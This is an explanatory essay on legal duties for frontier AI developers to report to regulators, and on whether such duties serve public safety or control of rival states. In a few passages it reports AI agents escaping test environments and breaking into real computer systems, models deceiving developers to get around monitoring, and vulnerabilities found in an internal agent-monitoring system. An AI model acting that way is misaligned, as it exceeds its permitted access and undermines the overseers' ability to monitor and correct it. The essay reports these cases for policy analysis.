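# Mandatory disclosure by AI developers: public safety or control of rival states?

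## What does mandatory disclosure by AI developers mean?

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to give specified information to a regulator, an international body, a standards committee or the public. The duties under debate fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable models. Supporters say such duties protect the public, while critics say they let powerful states watch and restrain their rivals.

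A company's home country might require it by law to notify the government before it trains a large model. The company would submit a form giving the start date, the expected size of the training run, the data centre, the safeguards against theft and the tests it plans to carry out. An official may simply file the form or ask for more tests. If the law allows, the official may also pass it to a counterpart abroad, or to the ministry that decides which countries can buy advanced chips. The same form can therefore have very different consequences for the company and for other states. Without a use restriction, which is a binding rule on what the recipient may do with disclosed information, the company has little say in who else receives the form.

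### Publication, verification, auditing and licensing

Disclosure is different from publication, verification and licensing. Publication makes information available to anyone, whereas a company can disclose a training run to a regulator in confidence. Verification means that someone else checks whether the disclosure is true and complete. One way to do this is an audit, in which an auditor compares a system or a company with a law or a standard. A licence is permission, which a state can grant or refuse.

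Legal writers define these categories differently. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues use "disclosure" only for information given to the public, and call a report to a government regulator "registration". Mandatory disclosure in the wider sense covers both. They also find the categories malleable. For example, some registration proposals would ban unregistered models, at which point registration begins to resemble licensing.

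The shift from one category to another can be deliberate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a path that starts with companies notifying the government of planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually a regulator could approve or refuse the run before it begins. Anyone judging a modest reporting rule therefore has some reason to ask what its drafters expect it to become.

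### What developers report, and to whom

A report can cover research findings about the developer's models, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It can cover model details: the size of the training run, the data, the design, and how the finished model is protected against theft. It can also cover applications and internal use, which includes what customers do with the model, what goes wrong, and how the company itself uses the model before release.

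Mandatory disclosure varies as much in who receives the information as in what developers disclose. There are twelve combinations of recipient and content, some already required by law and others only ideas.

| | The public | Home regulator | Foreign regulator | International body or standards committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research findings** | A summary of safety tests | Full test results before release | Results that one government's testers pass to another's | Evidence for a common method of testing |
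| **Model details** | A description of the training data | Date and size of a training run, protection against theft | Technical documents for a model on sale in its market | A count of runs above an agreed size |
| **Applications and internal use** | A list of the tasks a company gives its model | Accidents, and use inside the company before release | Accidents that harm its own residents | Incident reports in a shared format |

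Moving one cell to the right can completely change the politics of a rule. A company usually answers to a foreign regulator because it wants to sell in that regulator's market, and its home government may have no say in what happens to the documents. Reports also cross borders when regulators talk to each other. Belfield expects government AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, to want to tell one another such things as when a named company plans to begin training. That information would be useful for planning safety tests, but also to a rival's intelligence service.

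The usual argument for sending developers' reports to an international body is that some countries would otherwise be left out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that no handful of countries or companies can govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking of governance in general. Applying the principle to developers' reports has a drawback, because a body that includes every state might also give every state access to sensitive documents.

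### Training compute and thresholds

A disclosure law must specify which developers have to report. Many laws and proposals set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the duty to report applies above it. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". An American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most proposals for international treaties set lower thresholds, and the strictest, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, starts at 10²¹. According to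 Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and its GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵. The strictest proposal would therefore have covered GPT-2, while GPT-4 used twice the European threshold and a fifth of the old American one.

Lawmakers would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they know roughly how much computing they will use before they start. The chips are also physical, expensive and hard to hide. Still, compute is a rough proxy for ability. The link between the two is merely an observed pattern, and researchers disagree about whether to count computing used after a model's main training. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold.

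Only a few firms can afford the largest training runs, so a compute threshold determines which countries' companies have to report, even without naming any country. Belfield (2024) estimated that regulators would need to watch five to ten firms.

### The safety rationale and the control rationale

The safety rationale is the view that disclosure exists to prevent or limit harm to the public. On this view, disclosure is needed because the developer sees the test results first, has commercial reasons to keep bad ones quiet, and bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong. Belfield writes that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it or chose to tell them early. That is too late if the model can help someone build a weapon, or if a thief has already copied it. American state legislators who sponsored frontier AI laws make a similar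 argument in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), where they ask how to "best protect the public" and point to reports of AI agents hacking real companies. The argument also applies abroad if the harm can cross borders, as a pathogen or malicious software plainly can.

The control rationale is the view that disclosure exists to let powerful states monitor, slow or exclude rivals. "Control" here means control over other states, not human control of AI systems. More than 20 governments meant the second kind when they called for tighter control of frontier models in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

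Someone can hold the control view and still think AI is dangerous. A competitor can learn how far along a developer is from the date, size and location of a training run, and a security report may show where the developer is weak. A few states also dominate the supply of advanced chips and the richest markets. They can make reporting a condition of access to both, and a country that refuses then falls behind. Nothing forces these states to offer reciprocity, which means disclosing the same kind of information they demand.

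Some of the best material for this argument comes from people who favour disclosure. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would build on existing export controls and bar states without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing advanced chips. The same paper explores a joint project, led by the United States with its allies, to train frontier models. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn that states may try to use a monitoring body to gain access to frontier laboratories' technology, and they want safeguards against using the body for political ends. These passages show that the means of control would exist, but they are weak evidence that anyone designed disclosure for that purpose, and Trager and colleagues raise the danger in order to prevent it.

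Public safety and control of rival states can both be rationales for the same rule, because access that proves a developer's compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Researchers call this the transparency–security trade-off.

### Purpose, motive and effect

People arguing about disclosure often confuse a measure's stated purpose, its makers' motives, and its effects. The stated purpose is in the text or in what the sponsors say about it. The motives can't be observed directly. The effects show up later, in who reports, who learns what, and who loses a market or a shipment of chips.

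A disclosure rule's effect can differ from its purpose, even when the government is honest about that purpose. Guha and colleagues point out that AI rules which advance legitimate public aims may still favor powerful incumbents and reduce competition. They are writing about companies, but the point also applies to states. A government could adopt a reporting threshold purely out of fear of accidents and end up slowing down a poorer country's only serious laboratory. It could also adopt one to monitor a rival and happen to catch a dangerous model in time.

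Motives are also mixed, especially when the stated reason is "national security". Belfield attributes the first wave of frontier rules to profound national security concerns, above all that new systems might help malicious actors create cyberweapons or even biological weapons. That is a safety concern because such weapons threaten the public, whereas worry about a rival government's faster progress belongs to the control rationale. A minister can vote for a reporting rule with both in mind and never have to say which mattered more. Outsiders can read the rule and observe its effects, but they have to guess at the motive, so a verdict based on motive alone will usually be unreliable.

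### Early proposals for an international body

The idea of an international overseer for AI drew wide attention in 2023. No government has built the bodies proposed that year, but people still use the proposals' vocabulary.

Belfield recounts that in mid-2023 academics, companies, states and public figures including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. In Belfield's later, more detailed version, an International AI Agency would do the same two jobs for frontier AI. It would monitor companies and their computing clusters, at first remotely and perhaps later through visits to data centres.

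Trager and colleagues instead modelled their proposal on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Their International AI Organization would certify states. Each company would deal with its own national regulator, and the organisation would judge whether that regulator met international standards. Member states would enforce certification by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold specialised chips. They chose this design partly because it keeps foreign inspectors away from frontier laboratories, though the organisation could also monitor firms directly for any state that asked.

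According to Belfield, critics of the nuclear comparison objected that states did not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA had itself failed. Belfield answers the second objection well. The trained model is software, but training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. Belfield acknowledges that this answer depends on frontier training staying that large and concentrated.

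By August 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories had taken up versions of these ideas. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted licensing, through an American agency that could block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred to start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the IAEA, with access to models and markets as leverage. All three wanted the United States to lead, which people who see disclosure as a way to control rival states could cite in support of their view.

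### Does any treaty require reports to an international body?

No treaty in force at the end of 2026 obliges AI developers to report to an international body. The most likely candidate is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states, according to the article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Further ratifications in the last days of October would therefore have come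 too late to bring it into force before 2027.

The convention would not create the missing duty even if it entered into force. It binds states, and the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so a developer's report would still go to a regulator.

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create China's newer initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists aims such as international cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, but no reporting duty for developers. Eight more countries joined soon after, while the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

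United Nations member states have so far only held talks on AI governance. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the Geneva session of 6–7 July as the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject. The September call that Stanciuc reports goes further, asking for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. It also invites UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that a day later, at a high-level Security Council meeting, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them, and that Altman and Amodei made related requests.

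## What must developers already report, and to whom?

Developers of advanced AI are already legally required to report in the European Union, California and China, and New York's requirements begin on 1 January 2027. The required reports differ greatly, but almost all go to officials of the government that made the law or to the public.

### The European Union

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act fall on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold. It supervises the developers through its AI Office.

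The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive notice well before there is a product. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test, but the Commission decides. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

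Under *Article 53*, also in the European Commission's text, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date, but they have to give it to the AI Office or a national authority only on request. *Annex XI* to the European Union's Act lists the contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the reasons for key design choices, where the data came from, the computing power used, the training time and the energy consumed. Developers of systemic-risk models must add their test results and, where applicable, an account of their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. All providers must also publish a summary of their training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses a systemic risk.

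Developers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Act doesn't say how many days that is. For the deadlines, and for much else, one has to read the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI.) The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

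- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report includes an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern of near misses.

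The Code also calls for a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on sale. The developer must explain in it why it considers the risks acceptable, give all relevant test results with at least five random samples from each test, and describe its defences against theft. The report also covers the developer's plans for the model over the next six months and any developments that could change the overall risk, such as an architecture that makes training much more efficient or a better way to spread training across several sites. A regulator could use such information to prepare for more dangerous models, but it is also about the most useful information a competitor could get.

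Developers must give the AI Office the full Model Report, including trade secrets, unless a national security law that binds them requires redactions. The US or Chinese government could therefore use such a law to keep parts of a report from the EU. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Developers normally send updates on their most capable models every six months. The public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

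The experts who chaired the drafting expected these duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must satisfy the Commission by other means.

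The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office had already been receiving information from developers for a year by then, and it still prefers talks to sanctions. If talks fail, it can demand documents or access to a model, or have the model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

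*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act comes close to restricting how the Commission may use developers' reports. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers under the Act, and they must protect it and delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. But the same article lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU without the developer's consent, provided that the exchange is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement is in place. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office to make greater use of its position internationally, since it would have "unique information" about developers' risk management. They added that it should respect trade secrets and watch for security risks.

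### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Much of what California's law requires is disclosed to the public. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the originals for five years.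 The law does not require the model's architecture, its parameter count or a plan for the next six months, so a rival would learn much less from a Californian report than from a European one.

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

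California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to tell California, whereas the European Code would require a report within five days. That is odd if the purpose of SB 53 is to keep watch on rivals, and a bit odd even for a safety law, because a stolen model can do damage later. California does, however, require a report, even if no one has been hurt, when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

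These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 does not list foreign governments or international bodies as recipients. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report, but the law sets no limit on what a federal agency may do with it afterward. From 2027 the Office will also produce a yearly summary with the developers' names removed. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

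New York's law originally differed from California's but is now close to it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendments she had negotiated. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of the text with California's and adopted its definition of which models the law covers. The original definition had also depended on whether training cost more than $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

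New York's law differs from California's mainly in its reporting deadline and its regulator. Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write its own rules, so the duties may grow without another vote in the legislature. The office and the state's Attorney General can both enforce parts of the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists civil penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

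California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, and a developer who follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. New York's office has a similar power. If Congress or a federal agency creates such a rule, incident reports could go to the federal government instead of the states.

### China

China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, in force since March 2022, require providers to file details of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. There is no compute threshold. Providers have ten working days after launch to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and a description for publication.

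The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) extended this filing duty to chatbots and other generative services with the same kind of influence, and added a security assessment. The filing is formally a registration, but it works more like a licence because companies have waited for the regulator's clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. During an inspection, officials can also ask the provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

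Both sets of rules tell officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and neither provides for sending filings abroad. Fines under the 2022 rules run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also suspend a service. They can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

China's rules don't fit either rationale neatly. They mainly regulate what people inside China read and say, so they protect the government from domestic dissent at least as much as they protect the public from AI. Beijing learns a good deal from them about Chinese developers, but little about foreign laboratories that offer no service in China.

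### What the United States required in 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, directed developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Department of Commerce about their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

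The order also required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Among these regimes, this is the clearest case of a state using disclosure to watch foreign developers. The requirement was in the same order as the safety tests, and its stated reason, malicious cyber activity, was a safety concern as well as a security one.

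Members of Congress have since put forward three main proposals: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December.

### Voluntary reporting

The closest thing to regular reporting to an international body is a questionnaire. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, opened a framework for companies to report how they follow it. Companies describe in their own words how they assess risks, secure their models, handle incidents and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers,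 so they contain no confidential information that could leak. Participation is voluntary, and there is no fine for vague answers. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the first 20 sets of answers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. (The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.) On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). How much the companies disclose under the accord will depend on who can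 read the audits.

### Where the reports go

| | Who reports | What and when | Recipient | Confidentiality and onward sharing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Providers selling in the EU; heaviest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice in 2 weeks; documentation on request; under the Code, a Model Report by release and incidents in 2–15 days | AI Office and national authorities | Confidential; exchange with non-EU regulators possible | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
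| **California SB 53** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue over $500m | Framework; report at release; internal-use summaries every 3 months; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law; incident reports may go to the federal government | Up to $1m per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act (from 2027)** | Same models as California | Same framework and release report; incidents in 72 hours | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | Text largely follows California's | $1m, then $3m |
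| **China** | Public services able to influence opinion | Filing within 10 working days of launch; security assessment | Cyberspace Administration | Trade secrets confidential; no provision for sharing abroad | 10,000–100,000 yuan; suspension |
| **OECD/G7 framework** | Volunteers | Questionnaire on risk management | OECD, then the public | Answers are public | None |
| **White House accord** | Six companies | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | None |

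Developers report to an international body only under the OECD framework, and those reports contain only what companies are willing to make public. The laws refer to technical standards but don't require developers to report to the committees that write them. So no international agency is currently collecting developers' secrets.

The European and American laws offer more support for the control view. The EU collects detailed documents from companies based elsewhere and can share them with friendly regulators. California collects less, but mostly from American companies, and can pass incident reports to the federal government. Neither law offers foreign governments anything in return. Still, the EU has few frontier developers of its own and the United States has many, so the European rules mostly let a weaker AI power get information about companies in stronger ones, the reverse of what one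 would expect if the purpose were control.

### Military, security and research exemptions

The EU Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. The exemption covers only exclusive use, so a developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army still has duties for the civilian side. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that the line is hard to draw because national security and ordinary public security overlap.

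California's law has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer might therefore have to assess a danger created by a private customer but not the same danger created by a Pentagon project. China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a system that only the army uses. Such exemptions are common in national law and don't prove a hidden motive, but they mean that governments ask civilian developers for information that they don't publish about their own military AI.

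Research exemptions leave a different gap. The EU Act excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* repeats these exemptions. Yet Article 52 requires notice as soon as a developer knows that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, and signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout development. It isn't clear how these provisions fit together when something goes wrong in a laboratory. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that the EU has made inquiries to both companies about tests in which AI agents escaped and hacked outside systems, and that some lawyers think the research exemption covers those tests.

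China's generative AI rules likewise exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. By contrast, duties under California's law begin when training does, and its quarterly summaries cover internal use. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house may therefore have to report the risks to California's emergency office but file nothing with China's internet regulator.

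## How is disclosure meant to protect the public, and does it?

A report to a regulator improves public safety only if someone acts on it. For example, an official might delay a release, or another laboratory might fix the reported fault in its own systems. Supporters of disclosure expect five main benefits, each of which depends on different information and different people.

| Benefit | Information needed | Who must act | Unnecessary detail |
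|---|---|---|---|
| **Early warning** | What new models can do, including those still in-house | Regulators, safety institutes, and defenders such as software companies | How the developer trained the model |
| **Learning from incidents** | What happened, why the safeguards failed, how the developer fixed them | Other developers and testers | Names of staff and victims, working attack code |
| **Outside checks** | The evidence behind a safety claim, and access to the models | Independent evaluators | Plans for unrelated products |
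| **Accountability** | A specific promise, and records showing whether the company kept it | Prosecutors, courts, customers, investors | The model's design |
| **Fewer surprises between states** | Notice of a serious accident or a big jump in ability | Foreign governments | Where the data centres are, how the developer made the jump |

None of these requires a developer to hand over its model weights or training recipe. The EU's documentation rules require developers to disclose training methods and key design choices anyway, so either officials have another use for this information or the rules require too much.

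Before California passed SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat transparency as a means to ends such as accountability and better-informed decisions. They want lawmakers to be clear about their goal when setting disclosure thresholds. Under their motto, "trust but verify", companies publish information and outsiders check it. If an incident report reveals a danger, an existing agency may have the power to deal with it. If none does, lawmakers can see which powers are missing and add them.

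### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

Early warning gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company disclosed this ability before releasing the model, which gave software makers a chance to look for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Software makers didn't need to know how Anthropic had trained the model to do this. Similarly, a developer can report that a model gave dangerous help with biological weapons without repeating what the model said.

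The public may never see a company's most capable model. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic revealed that its staff were heavily using a system called Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release it. A law that requires reports only at release would not have covered it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which revealed Model 2, also contained an easily missed warning about how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic watches for the point at which AI has doubled the pace, because models might then start to improve faster than people can make them safe. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit in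 Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to its own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the assessment applied to, which is a long delay for an early warning, especially one about AI progress speeding up.

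### What could companies disclose about internal models?

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice spells out what a developer should report about the models it uses internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose four categories of information to report. They define an internal model by the work it does, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, so a model sold to the public also counts if the company uses it for these jobs.

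| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Benchmark scores, gap between internal and public models, share of computing spent on internal models | Outsiders can see sudden jumps and how fast the company is automating research | Rivals learn of a new training run early, or speed up in response | Tell regulators first and the public later, publish rounded figures |
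| **Usage** | Tasks given to models, how long they work unsupervised, share of training-code changes that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident could do | Rivals learn the company's working methods, and the company may look careless | Publish a summary, give details to trusted evaluators |
| **Safety mitigations** | Monitoring systems, attempts to defeat them, results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Thieves, or the models themselves, learn how to evade the safeguards | Send details through secure channels |
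| **Governance** | Banned uses, who has access, what happens when a model misbehaves | Outsiders can spot missing rules and excessive concentration of access | Companies avoid looking for problems they would have to report | Keep some reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues give a good example of how disclosing safety mitigations helps. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing them before Anthropic had fixed them would have been dangerous. It was enough for the company to learn of the vulnerabilities and for others to learn that an outsider had tested the system.

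They would start with four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- the misbehaviour that a company watches for, and its planned response
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- the safeguards in place
- how much of the change to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

The last of the four is probably the best. A regulator would learn a lot from a single percentage about whether people are still supervising the work, and the figure would give competitors little help in copying it.

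The share of computing devoted to internal use is harder to handle. It is a useful sign of how quickly AI is taking over AI research, but if a company published it for safety reasons, a rival that saw it jump might move its own computing the same way, which could speed up the race. The paper's remedy is to report such figures confidentially to regulators or to evaluators who have signed non-disclosure agreements. The public then has to rely on those people to raise the alarm.

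The framework's main weakness, as its authors acknowledge, is that outsiders may have no way of checking a report. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, because California's maximum fine is tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that bear the law's main duties, and a written record is useful only if someone finds out the truth.

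### Learning from incidents

The classic case for sharing incidents comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly on that approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

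In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator because people are reluctant to confess mistakes to an authority that can punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports and issues hazard alerts. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports don't measure how often a problem occurs.

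On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three separate incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of outside review helped uncover it.

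All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. If the January incident had come to light in January, the partner could have fixed the fault and warned its other clients. But California's reporting deadline starts on discovery, so it does not help with an incident that nobody has noticed. California also requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so Anthropic may have had no duty to report these break-ins even after finding them.

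Critics of incident reporting worry that regulators will receive more trivial reports than they can handle. In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had been required to report every flag, the regulator would have received millions of false alarms along with the four real cases. A rule covering only confirmed break-ins would have produced four reports, but the regulator would have relied on the developer's own model to find them.

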